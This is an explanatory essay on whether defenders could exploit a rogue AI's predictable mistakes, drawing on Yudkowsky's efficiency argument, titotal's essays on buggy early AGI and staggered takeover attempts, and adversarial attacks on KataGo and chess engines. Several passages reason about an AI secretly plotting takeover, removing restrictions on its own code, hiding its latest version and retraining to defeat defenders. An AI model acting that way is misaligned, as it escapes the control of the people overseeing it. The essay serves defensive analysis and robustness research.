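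How close existing machines come to efficiency is uncertain, even in chess. One Arbital entry uses a 2015 chess engine to illustrate the idea, while another describes instrumentally efficient agents as unknown outside very limited domains and gives tic-tac-toe as its clear example. Neither entry gives an example of a machine that plans efficiently in the world at large, so applying the argument to a rogue AI requires extrapolating far beyond these games.

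### When an agent foresees an error and makes it anyway

Step 5 is plausible for numerical estimates, because an agent that knows its estimate is 10% too high can adjust it. Other biases are harder to remove. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to people who know the trick. But those people can measure the lines with a ruler. Similarly, a machine that knows it miscounts coffee mugs can have another program count them, provided it has time and realises that it can't trust itself in this situation.

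An agent can know the right answer and still fail to act on it, as language models did when playing matching pennies. Correcting one predictable habit can also create another.

In *The bullseye framework*, the blogger and computational physicist titotal argues that an agent has to correct its flaws using a mind that is itself flawed. For example, a reasoner that starts out almost certain that the earth is flat may respond to contrary evidence by adopting more elaborate conspiracy theories instead of changing its mind.

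Suppose a reasoner gives a round earth a probability of one in a billion and a flat earth with faked photographs from space a probability of one in a thousand. Nearly all the rest goes to a flat earth with honest photographs. The reasoner then sees photographs of a round earth. These rule out a flat earth with honest photographs and are equally likely under the other two possibilities. If the reasoner applies the rules of probability correctly, its probability for a round earth rises to about one in a million, and its probability for a conspiracy to fake the photographs rises from 0.1% to over 99.999%.

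An agent can't detect that its belief is wrong by introspection alone. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) defines an "ignorant" agent by the distance between its belief, ρ, and the correct belief, ρ*. The agent has only ρ, so to learn that the two differ, it has to make predictions and see them fail. But the flat-earther has an explanation for each failed prediction.

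A system trained to predict the world would do badly on flight times and time zones if it believed the earth was flat, so training would probably remove that belief. False beliefs are more likely to survive where nothing has ever tested them. Step 5 is therefore more convincing for errors that have often hurt the system's performance than for errors that never mattered until the conflict began.

The machine's design could also keep it from correcting an error it has detected. Its developers might have built it to carry out whatever its planning component produces, even if another component identifies the plan as disastrous. A highly capable system would have a strong reason to remove such a restriction, but it would need access to its own code and some confidence that the change wouldn't damage its other abilities or alter its aims.

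### What humans may know that the agent does not

Insider trading is a well-known exception to the market analogy. People with private information about a company can predict its share price, and Yudkowsky is sceptical of people who claim to do so with public information.

Defenders can have private information too. Suppose they secretly disconnect a backup generator that a rogue AI is relying on. The AI may know that people do this and correctly estimate that one generator in twenty is disconnected, but the defenders know which one. In the formula above, *H* now includes their secret, so they can predict an error in the AI's estimate even though its reasoning is faultless, which means the AI isn't efficient relative to them on this point.

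Step 3 is therefore false as a general claim, and this gap in the argument seems the most promising one for defenders. They could exploit it without finding a flaw in the machine's mind, but they would need to keep a secret from the machine and be right that it didn't know. Keeping the secret could be very difficult if the machine can read their messages. The same secret would rarely work twice, since the machine would learn about it the first time.

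Language models can make mistakes because they lack information, even when nobody is hiding it deliberately. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, a 2024 paper, examines systems that learn to act by predicting what other agents would do. It argues that even large ones should fall short of the best performance on tasks where those agents relied on information the model can't access. For example, a model might be trained on the decisions of doctors who had seen a scan that is missing from the records. The model has to guess a treatment, and may then treat its guess as evidence of what the scan showed. The paper connects such "auto-suggestive delusions" with the tendency of language models to make things up. A known remedy is to keep training the model as it acts, so a rogue system that kept learning might overcome the weakness.

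There may also be limits on how well a machine can predict its opponents. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Foster and Young's conclusion that in some strategic situations even perfectly rational agents can't learn to predict one another just by watching each other's behavior. A rogue AI might therefore fail to foresee the defenders' plan, but they might fail to foresee its plan for the same reason.

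### Whether the agent considers everything that humans can

An agent may have all the relevant information without having drawn the relevant conclusion. Formal models of knowledge often leave out this distinction. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013) explains that the traditional model implies logical omniscience, meaning that anyone who knows a set of facts also knows everything that follows from them. For example, the model implies that a child who has learned the rules of chess knows whether White can force a win.

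No real machine is logically omniscient, but Yudkowsky's argument requires only that the agent reach the conclusions its human opponents reach. Step 3 shows only that the agent *could* follow each human line of thought. There are a great many humans, with different backgrounds and odd ideas, and the agent has limited time, so it has to decide which lines of thought to pursue.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that instrumental efficiency requires an agent to search at least as wide a space of strategies as humans can. This requirement is part of the definition of efficiency, so it isn't evidence that a trained system will meet it. Training teaches a system to search where searching has worked before. Go programs that beat every champion can still lose to a trick, so superhuman performance in a domain does not guarantee efficiency there.

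A rogue AI built on a language model would have advantages that a Go program lacks. It could read about other systems' weaknesses, consider what an enemy might try, and have copies of itself attack its plans. Whether it would still miss an exploit depends largely on how hard the exploit is to find. Yudkowsky's informal test is whether the machine would miss something that seems obvious to a person after five minutes' thought, and a very capable machine probably wouldn't. His argument is therefore strong against plans that rely on paradoxes or riddles, but much weaker against exploits that a laboratory might find through months of computer search, using a copy of the machine and a lot of computing power.

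### Whether efficiency is the threshold that matters

Large corporations are powerful without being efficient. A company's share price often jumps when it fires a chief executive whom investors had considered a mistake for years. The error persisted because investors couldn't make money by correcting it. Yudkowsky uses such cases to argue that corporations aren't superintelligences.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied on Arbital that very few arguments about superintelligence depend on epistemic efficiency. People usually worry about systems that are smarter than humans in some ways, and in his view neither the safety problem nor a system's economic value changes in kind when the system becomes smarter in every way. He considers efficiency sufficient for many of the effects people care about but necessary for almost none of them. He also thinks that assuming efficiency makes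 the safety problem easier. As a first step, he is willing to assume that a system is epistemically efficient relative to an average college graduate.

He allows one exception, which is that the threshold does affect how hard it is for humans to do anything useful. Exploiting a machine's mistakes falls under that exception, so his reply does not refute Yudkowsky's argument on this narrow question. But it also implies that a machine could be too strong to stop long before it was efficient, just as a person can see exactly what a corporation is doing wrong and still lose to it in court.

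A response to Christiano concedes that people often assume efficiency, meaning that an agent makes no error humans can predict, when their conclusion needs much less. It defends the idea as a quick answer to anyone who predicts that a very capable AI will pursue a goal in one way when a better strategy is available. It also calls efficiency "an extremely plausible thing to expect given enough raw cognitive power", a claim about where development leads that includes no timeline.

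### Mistakes that humans would not recognise

A superintelligence might keep making mistakes at the edge of its ability without giving humans anything to exploit. People usually learn a skill by failing at it. Theory reduces the number of failures, but much of it came from earlier failures. A machine attempting something radically new would have no earlier attempts to learn from, so it would probably get some things wrong. Its mistakes would involve engineering or physics that humans barely understood, and they could make the machine more dangerous, since it might kill people by accident.

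Some people doubt that a rogue AI would need to fail very often, because existing records may contain enough unused information to make many new things possible, and accurate simulations could replace some experiments. This dispute matters less to defenders than it first appears, because humans may be unable to exploit the errors an AI does make, just as no chimpanzee could have exploited the error in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

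Recognising a mistake is difficult partly because a clever move can look like a blunder. Suppose that for every real blunder, a machine makes 20 clever moves that look like blunders to humans. Defenders who attack whenever they think they see a blunder will be right once in 21 attempts. If the machine can predict how they will react, it can also fake blunders to provoke attacks.

People have trouble recognising errors even in systems that are far from efficient. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), reviewing AI output doesn't reliably catch mistakes. Developers also can't list in advance every way an agent might fail, because they build agents to handle tasks without step-by-step instructions. The paper concludes that people need to supervise agents as they run. Defenders would have to monitor a rogue AI in a similar way, but without its cooperation.

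### The case for buggy early systems

titotal accepts that some possible machine could defeat humanity, but expects the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, to be full of bugs. All humans have mental flaws and all complex programs have bugs, so *The bullseye framework* treats flaws as the default assumption for AGI too. Developers will remove the ones that affect the system's main job. They have less reason to remove the others, and titotal points out that Bobby Fischer's conspiracy theories did nothing to harm his chess.

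In the discussion of *The first AGI will be a buggy mess*, titotal distinguishes the capability a machine needs to escape and attack humanity from the capability it needs to win. titotal believes winning requires much more, so many machines would attack and fail before one could succeed. titotal argues that nobody is going to debug the geopolitical abilities of an AI designed to build paperclips.

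One objection in that discussion is that an AGI would know its own weaknesses and plan around them. If it couldn't do a backflip, it would choose a plan without backflips or find a way to practise. titotal replied that a takeover can't avoid steps the AGI would be weak at, because no training data exist for running a secret worldwide conspiracy and the many people involved would behave unpredictably. Another participant thought the gap between the thresholds might be narrow, since Go programs went from beating some good players to beating the best within months. titotal answered that Go programs can practise against themselves at machine speed, and that self-driving cars, which must handle freak events on real roads, took far longer than people expected.

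How an AI's developers train it probably matters more than either comparison. titotal agreed that a system trained across a huge number of domains would be much more likely to succeed at a takeover than one trained only to solve mathematics problems. A comment on *The bullseye framework* argues that companies will want AI that can plan strategy, manage large organisations, write secure software and persuade people. Those are many of the skills a takeover would need, and developers would have good reason to fix the AI's mistakes in them.

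Some of titotal's evidence in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (2024) is also out of date. The essay cites ChatGPT 3.5 confidently contradicting itself about a falling elephant, and a comparison in which that model invented 31% of its medical references and its successor invented 29%. Today's models are much stronger, but titotal's more general point, that a system can be brilliant in one area and foolish in another, doesn't depend on those examples.

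The same essay adds an argument that doesn't require defenders to predict any particular error. titotal imagines a thousand AIs secretly plotting against humanity, each of which would need ten years of preparation to have an 80% chance of winning. Each AI estimates how long it needs, and the estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of two years. The most overconfident AI attacks first, typically after a little less than four years. With only ten AIs, the first attack typically comes after about seven and a half years.

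These results rely on the AIs making independent errors. With three independent AIs, the chance that none attacks early is one in eight, and with ten it is about one in a thousand. But a thousand copies of one model might all make nearly the same estimate, and then the number of copies would hardly matter. A capable AI might also realise that whoever attacks first has probably been too optimistic, and wait longer to compensate. titotal doubts that every AI would be so cautious, because one that waits risks discovery or the arrival of a stronger rival.

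If titotal is right, people could benefit from a mistake they had not foreseen by surviving a failed attack and tightening security before the next one. AI safety researchers call such an event a warning shot. *Preparing for a warning shot* notes that early arguments about AI safety often assumed there wouldn't be one, and considers that assumption weaker now that AI abilities have proved so uneven.

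Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares still reject the idea that a superintelligence must have a weakness people can use. In the online supplement to their 2025 book, *Won't we be able to exploit the AI's critical weakness?* dismisses the idea as "Hollywood logic", and *Won't machines be fundamentally uncreative, or otherwise fatally flawed?* imagines a film made by dodos in which human invaders freeze in existential despair just long enough for the birds to peck them to death. No such flaw saved the real dodos. The example is a good answer to anyone who thinks that great strengths must come with a fatal flaw, but it doesn't show that a particular machine lacks one.

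*Will there be warning shots?* answers "Maybe", and adds that people must prepare now to make use of one. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to work out what had gone wrong and fix it. Defenders who survived a rogue AI's first mistake would need to understand the AI well enough to do the same.

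## Experiments on Go programs that beat champions and lose to a trick

The board game Go is a good test of whether a very capable machine can still make errors that people can predict, because researchers can play against copies of the strongest programs as often as they like. The trick that Wang and colleagues found is simple enough for an amateur to learn.

### How KataGo chooses its moves

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all the empty points next to it, which are called the group's liberties. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game.

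KataGo, which the computer scientist David Wu published in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues chose it as their target. Its core is a neural network, a mathematical function whose internal numbers, or weights, change during training. For any position, the network gives each possible move a probability and estimates the chance of winning.

KataGo trains by playing against itself. Training then adjusts the network's weights so that its move probabilities better match the choices KataGo made after looking ahead, and its estimates of the outcome better match how the games ended. The improved network produces better games to learn from. The version that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on about 57 million games.

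KataGo looks ahead with a tree search. It follows one promising line of play until it reaches a position it hasn't examined, has the network evaluate that position, and updates its estimates for the moves that led there. One such trip is a visit, so a program playing with 4,096 visits examines roughly 4,096 positions before each move. On its own turns in these imagined games, the search picks the move *m* with the highest value of

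V(*m*) + α · P(*m*) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(*m*))

V(*m*) is the average estimate for the positions examined after *m*, and P(*m*) is the probability that the network gave *m*. n(*m*) is the number of times the search has visited *m*, N is the number of times it has visited the position before *m*, and α is a constant. The first part favours moves that have looked good so far, and the second favours moves with a high P(*m*) that the search has rarely tried. On the opponent's turns, the search looks for the move that seems worst for KataGo.

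The network therefore both suggests which lines of play to search and evaluates the resulting positions. Unlimited search would correct any mistake the network makes, but a limited search may never reach the position where the mistake shows, because the network rates every position before it as safe.

Without any search, KataGo plays like a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimated that it becomes superhuman at about 128 visits, and that at 512 visits it is more than 600 rating points above the best human. With a gap that large, the stronger player should win about 97% of games.

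### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The adversary could submit any position to KataGo's network and get the output, but not the weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access. During games, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

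In ordinary self-play, the search predicts the opponent's moves as if the opponent were the program itself. The adversary's search instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, so it could plan around them, including the bad ones.

An adversary that always loses has little to learn from, so Wang and colleagues started theirs against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to later ones whenever it won often enough. Once it could beat the newest network without search, they raised KataGo's search step by step to as many as 131,072 visits.

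The adversary first learned to make KataGo pass too early. It secured one corner and scattered stones across the rest of the board. Human players would usually agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them before counting. But under the computer rules in use, KataGo earned no points for territory that still contained enemy stones. After KataGo passed, the adversary passed too and won on points. KataGo made this mistake in 247 of 250 games, each time with an estimated chance of winning above 99.5%.

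KataGo lost under rules that it had trained on. Some people suspected that it was only following human etiquette, but Wang and colleagues had switched off its features for human-style play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, an early version of the research, describes only this trick, the less impressive of the two that the team eventually found. The adversary behind the published results could not exploit KataGo once KataGo used 32 or more visits. A few lines of code that stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open also defeated the adversary completely.

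The patch created a new weakness. In some Go positions, whoever moves next loses stones, so the right move is to pass. Another adversary learned to steer the patched KataGo into such positions, though this adversary lost to the unpatched version.

### Capturing the ring

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched program. This adversary learned to make KataGo build a large ring of connected stones and then to capture the ring.

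In one game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began to build a small group that looked dead, and KataGo's stones gradually formed a ring around it. From move 74 the adversary surrounded the ring from outside, which took more than 100 moves. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its stones with a move that someone who had played for a few months might have found. It played elsewhere and lost the whole ring.

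In a typical loss, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture, when it was too late to save the ring of stones.

The adversary used only 600 visits per move in all of these matches:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
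| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The last row is based on only 50 games, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Even 58% would be remarkable, because at 10 million visits KataGo takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer and is far stronger than any human.

Training the adversary took about a million games and about 14% of the computing power that went into KataGo. An earlier version had used 7.6% and already won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. But for most of its training, the adversary struggled against any version of KataGo that used search, and a team that had stopped sooner might have concluded that search made KataGo safe.

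### Losing to beginners

The adversary is bad at Go. Tony Wang, the lead researcher and a novice player, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another, according to *Human games*, the project's collection of matches between people and programs. When Wang and colleagues let the public play it on an online server for a month, it ranked at about beginner level.

KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat beginners, beginners beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. These results are non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors, so no single ranking from weakest to strongest can describe them. Earlier research had suggested that games like Go lose most of this non-transitivity at high levels of skill. Defenders who lose to a machine in every ordinary contest may still be able to beat it with a specialised plan.

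### A human learns the trick

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played the ring attack without a computer's help. *Human games* reports that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on a popular Go server. In the remaining game, Pelrine captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

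Pelrine also won after giving the same program nine handicap stones, which are free moves at the start of the game. With that advantage, a top professional would almost certainly beat any human or machine.

Pelrine said in PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* that the attack was "not completely trivial" but not "super-difficult" to learn. Moves in the corners drew KataGo's play away from the ring. Pelrine added that a human opponent would easily have spotted the plan.

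The same weakness exists in other programs. Wang and colleagues had not trained the adversary against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs, but it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A single attempt at the same attack would almost certainly fail, but at a 6.1% win rate, defenders who could retry without penalty would have about a 72% chance of winning at least once in 20 games.

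Pelrine did much better than the adversary against Leela Zero, winning six of nine games at 4,096 visits and another at 100,000. The comparison isn't exact, because the adversary faced Leela Zero at up to 40,000 visits. Still, it seems that the adversary had partly memorised KataGo's habits, while Pelrine understood the idea and could adapt it. Other players have since used the ring attack against several more programs.

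### Why KataGo misjudges rings

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small overlapping patches, so information about distant stones has to travel from patch to patch. Wu's suggested explanation is that such a network learns a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups.

For example, the network might add up a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. This method counts each liberty once if the group branches like a tree, but if the group forms a ring, a total can travel round it and the network can count the same liberties again, which makes the group look much safer than it is. Nobody has shown that KataGo calculates exactly this way. But when Wang and colleagues broke a ring by changing the colour of one stone, many versions of KataGo gave a very different evaluation, even though the change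 made almost no difference to the game.

Ordinary training was unlikely to correct this. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), the team's account for general readers, notes that such positions are rare in human games. In self-play, the same network plays both sides, so if it doesn't detect that a ring is vulnerable, neither side attacks it and the training games contain no evidence of the mistake.

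### Whether more search helps

More search does help. Wang and colleagues took ten positions, all from games against an earlier adversary, in which KataGo had searched for 1,600 visits and made its losing move. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them.

But an adversary that trains against deeper search learns to set deeper traps. In a sample of games against 1,600 visits, the decisive mistake came about six moves before the capture on average, compared with about eight against 10 million visits. Those two extra moves matter a great deal because each one multiplies the number of possible continuations. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits, a search of 1 billion visits still chose a losing move every time.

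This bears on whether a rogue AI could avoid exploits by thinking longer. Extra search protected KataGo against traps that were just shallow enough for it to find, but helped much less when the same flawed judgement decided which moves to search.

### Three failed defences

If people can explain the ring attack to a beginner, it should be possible to train a superhuman program to resist it. In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. After the early retraining, Wu said in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that KataGo was "probably still quite exploitable". It had learned mostly about positions shortly before the capture and would need more rounds of training to learn about earlier ones.

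By May 2023 the original adversary could not win any of 400 games against a retrained network that used search. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of its games against that network at 4,096 visits. It still used a ring, but in a different part of the board. Its win rate against the older KataGo fell from 97% to 56%, so an exploit that works well against one version of a program can work less well against another.

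Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. They wanted a program that would not make game-losing blunders a human would avoid, and that an attacker could not beat without a lot of computing power. Go seemed a favourable case because an attacker has few legal moves and the programs are already very strong.

KataGo's later networks had more than twice as much of Wu's training on attack positions as the May 2023 network. An adversary that had stopped winning altogether recovered to a 92% win rate after further training, using only 8% as much computing power as the defence. Deeper search again made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, reports that one adversary beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. But another won 56% of games at 65,536 visits against the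 stronger May 2024 network.

Tseng and colleagues also found a trick that didn't involve a ring, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones when a rule against repeating earlier positions prevented it from recapturing. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well against deeper search. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes another attack, on the December 2023 network. Pelrine reproduced it in a game where KataGo used no search. The attack requires more precision as KataGo searches more, and people find it hard to learn.

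**Nine rounds of attack and defence.** Tseng and colleagues next trained KataGo against an adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. After each round, KataGo beat the adversary it had just trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. But the last adversary, trained after KataGo's final update, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. They also trained a separate adversary that had never played the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games at 512 visits with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

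All the adversaries in this contest captured rings. They varied the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it, and every variation was about equally easy for people to handle. KataGo seems to have learned a defence against each shape without learning the general rule.

Switching from a convolutional network to a vision transformer did not remove the vulnerability. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so it might have avoided the fault if the cause were the convolutional network's local view. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch to about the level of the best humans. An adversary with further training beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

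This is evidence that Wu's explanation of the weakness is incomplete, although a much deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play. A program that trains only against itself may settle on a method that works in those games and never encounter the situations where it fails.

All three defences increased the computing power needed for an attack, and training against one known attack took little computing power. Defending was harder when the attacker could adapt afterwards. In the nine-round contest, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, so a developer who could find attacks with less computing power might eventually fix every weakness. Tseng and colleagues also mention, but did not test, programs that keep learning while an attacker probes them.

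### KataGo in 2026

The May 2024 network is the newest one that Tseng and colleagues attacked, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test of a later one, so it is unclear whether a newly trained adversary could still beat today's KataGo. One probably could, because new adversaries beat each earlier repair.

A match in July 2026 provides some evidence about ordinary play. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, with a two-stone handicap in his favor in each game. The handicap was worth about 18 points. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* said KataGo could reportedly examine 26,000 variations within its 20-second limit.

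Shin doesn't appear to have used the ring attack. Before the match, Shin told Korea JoongAng Daily that clever moves could lure programs into mistakes in the days of AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, but that people now had to rely on skill. Shin had practised against a program of similar strength and at first lost every game, even with two extra stones.

Shin had not prepared for KataGo's second move in the opening game. In *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, Son quotes Shin as saying that the move may have been a mistake worth about one point, but that it made a month of preparation useless. Shin lost. A small error can help a machine if it takes the opponent away from a rehearsed plan, and defenders with a detailed script should expect this.

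After winning the match, Shin said that KataGo's weakness was being too perfect, because it took no desperate risks even when behind. Its search method may explain this. The search models the opponent as playing roughly as well as KataGo itself, so it gives little weight to traps that only a human would fall into. An opponent who starts ahead can rely on this caution, but Shin still had to play superbly to keep the lead.

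The best player in the world needed two extra stones to win by skill, but Pelrine used a trick to beat a version of KataGo even after giving it nine stones. The program Pelrine faced was older and weaker, but that can explain only a small part of the difference.

### How much of this would carry over to a rogue AI

People disagree about whether to call a program like this superhuman. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a blog post about the attack, rejects the label in its title. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases. That seems the better description, because KataGo beats everyone who plays normally.

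But KataGo is clearly not efficient relative to humans, because a person who knows the trick can predict the error long before it happens. Its history also shows how easily people could misjudge whether a machine is efficient. For about three years, enthusiasts and professionals trained with KataGo and used it to analyse their games, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited these weaknesses. In 2021 an observer could reasonably have concluded that no human would find a predictable error in its play.

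The same history gives reason to doubt that people would find a rogue AI's weakness in time. Go is one of the most studied games in the world, yet people needed a machine to find the ring attack. That machine played about a million practice games, starting against weaker versions of its target, and could query the target for its move in any position.

KataGo was an unusually convenient opponent by the four conditions for an exploit. An error existed, since KataGo lost games it was playing to win. Attackers could find the error because they had a copy of the program. A rogue AI's developers might also have a copy, or at least an earlier version, but they would need enough time and computing power to search it for weaknesses. They would also need a way to practise. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a computer can easily play a million games. Nobody has a simulator nearly as accurate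 for a struggle over control of a data centre or a power grid.

Attackers could also trigger the error when they wanted. KataGo had to answer every move and could only place a stone or pass. Pelrine needed well over 100 moves for some of the captures, and he had time because the program was falsely confident. A rogue AI might likewise ignore a danger it had misjudged, but it would not have to take turns, and it could act against the people preparing the trap.

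The last condition, that the machine doesn't correct the error first, held because KataGo didn't learn between games, so it could lose to Pelrine 14 times in much the same way. A person would probably have started to watch for rings after the second loss. Once Wu retrained KataGo, the original attack stopped working within months, and attackers had to develop new attacks to beat the new version. A rogue AI that could retrain itself could respond to attacks as Wu did, and if it kept its latest version secret, its opponents would lack the access that let Wang and Tseng's teams find new ones.

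Defenders would have a better chance against a system that could not safely retrain itself, perhaps because it lacked the computing power or because training might change its aims. The Go experiments suggest that defenders who have a copy of the system, or a close relative of it, should train adversaries against it before any conflict begins and have people study the attacks that succeed. An automated attack might fail against a slightly different version, but a person who understood why the attack worked could still adapt it.

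## Chess, poker and video games as tests of human against machine

People have tried for decades to trick programs at games other than Go, and in chess it used to work, so the ring attack on KataGo might not be peculiar to Go.

### Anti-computer chess

In the 2000s, a strong player who couldn't outcalculate a chess program could sometimes beat it by keeping the position closed, with the pawns locked together so that the pieces had few ways through. Programs of that time looked ahead a limited number of moves and then scored the resulting positions, giving a lot of weight to the pieces each side had left. In a closed position a plan may take 30 moves to have any effect, so the program didn't detect the danger until it was too late.

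The American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura used this method against Rybka, then the top program, in a 2008 game with three minutes per player. Copeland's *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess* describes how he let Rybka gain space until pawns blocked the whole board, then gave up both rooks for less valuable pieces. Rybka was ahead on material but couldn't get through. A chess game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and Rybka made a serious error by pushing a pawn to avoid that draw. Nakamura broke through, turned most of his pawns into bishops instead of queens, and gave checkmate after 271 moves.

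Copeland watched many such games online and remembers that masters first learned to hold Rybka to a draw, then found ways to win by trial and error. Rybka kept repeating the same strategic errors because it couldn't learn from them. The approach also worked in slower, more formal play. ChessBase's *The Milov vs Rybka Handicap Match* reports a closed game in which the grandmaster Vadim Milov, who started a pawn ahead, calmly built an attack while Rybka made waiting moves until it had no time left to counterattack.

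By 2014 the method had stopped working against the best programs. Naroditsky wrote in *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* that even the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, would have no chance in a short match against Stockfish or another top program. Nakamura then played Stockfish with help from an old copy of Rybka and lost, according to *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"*. A few years later, the grandmaster Andrew Tang scored only 4 points out of 44 against an early version of Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned by playing against itself, according to Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero*.

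Deeper search probably explains part of the change, since searching further ahead reveals slow plans earlier. Like KataGo, the newer programs also evaluate positions with neural networks, so they rely less on counting pieces. A network trained on thousands of blocked positions that ended in draws can give a blocked position a low value without calculating the moves that lead to a draw. The weakness in closed positions was easier to fix than KataGo's weakness with rings, perhaps because closed positions come up often in ordinary games and a program loses points when it misjudges them.

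Leela now uses closed positions against people. When it starts a game with fewer pieces than its opponent, it often blocks the board so that the human can't easily use the extra material.

### What an inconsistent evaluation proves

Modern chess programs still make errors that a beginner can recognise. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) found some without knowing the right answer in any position. If a board has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring it doesn't change who should win. A program that gives the two versions different values must be wrong about at least one.

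Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Let *v* be the true value of a position and let *a* and *b* be Leela's values for two equivalent versions of it. Then

|*a* − *v*| + |*b* − *v*| ≥ |*a* − *b*|

If *a* and *b* differ by more than 0.5, at least one of them is off by more than 0.25.

Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 boards without pawns and transformed each in seven ways. Leela's evaluation shifted by more than 0.5 on 0.09% of them, or about 180 boards. In a second test, they swapped the two players' sides in 400,000 positions from real games. The evaluation shifted by that much on under 0.01% of these positions.

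When Leela examined eight times as many positions before giving its evaluation, the number of failures fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the boards that produce the largest disagreements and varies them. It found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling, but fewer of the very small ones. It is debatable whether Leela is superhuman at the 400 positions per evaluation used in the main test, but it still failed when it examined 3,200.

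None of this amounts to an exploit. The check shows that one of two evaluations is wrong but not which one, and a wrong evaluation matters only if it leads to a worse move. An opponent would then have to steer the game into that exact position, and most of the boards that produced large shifts were artificial and hardly ever arise in play. The opponent would also have to be good enough to punish the mistake. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move that allowed a checkmating attack, and its estimate of its winning chances fell from 68% to 0% once the move was on the board. Nobody has shown how to make Leela repeat this blunder in a game that starts from the beginning.

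Consistency checks could still be useful to defenders because they let people catch errors in a system that knows more than they do. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model from 2023, for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, for the probability that it wouldn't. The two should add up to 100%, but in 10.9% of cases the total was off by more than 20 percentage points. A change to the instructions reduced this to 2.9%, but the model then became slightly less consistent when the same question was worded differently. Today's models are far stronger, so these rates are weak evidence of how consistent they are.

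### Winning without an exploit

People can beat a better player without a trick if they start with a large enough advantage. Chess players can measure how large by playing odds games, in which the stronger side begins without one or more of its pieces.

*When do brains beat brawn in chess?* describes an experiment by titotal to test the idea that a sufficiently intelligent AI could overcome any shortage of resources. The human player, rated about 1100, had practically no chance against Stockfish in a normal game, but won 2% of games when Stockfish started without a rook, about half when it lacked its two bishops, and 90% when it lacked its queen.

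Stockfish is a poor choice for the test because, like KataGo, it rarely sets traps that only a weaker player would fall into. Leela's developers first used one of its ordinary networks for odds games, then trained one specially for them, and the results changed quickly. The table gives results from the human players' side.

| Opponent | Date | Leela starts without | Time per player | Won | Drawn | Lost |
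|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara | March 2024 | A knight | Mostly 3 minutes | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Awonder Liang | December 2024 | A knight | Mostly 3 minutes | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Joel Benjamin | January 2025 | A knight | 60 minutes | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | May 2025 | A knight | 3 minutes | 1 | 2 | 13 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Mid-2025 | A rook | 3 minutes | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 17 players in Jerusalem | November 2025 | A rook | 90 minutes | 5 | 8 | 18 |

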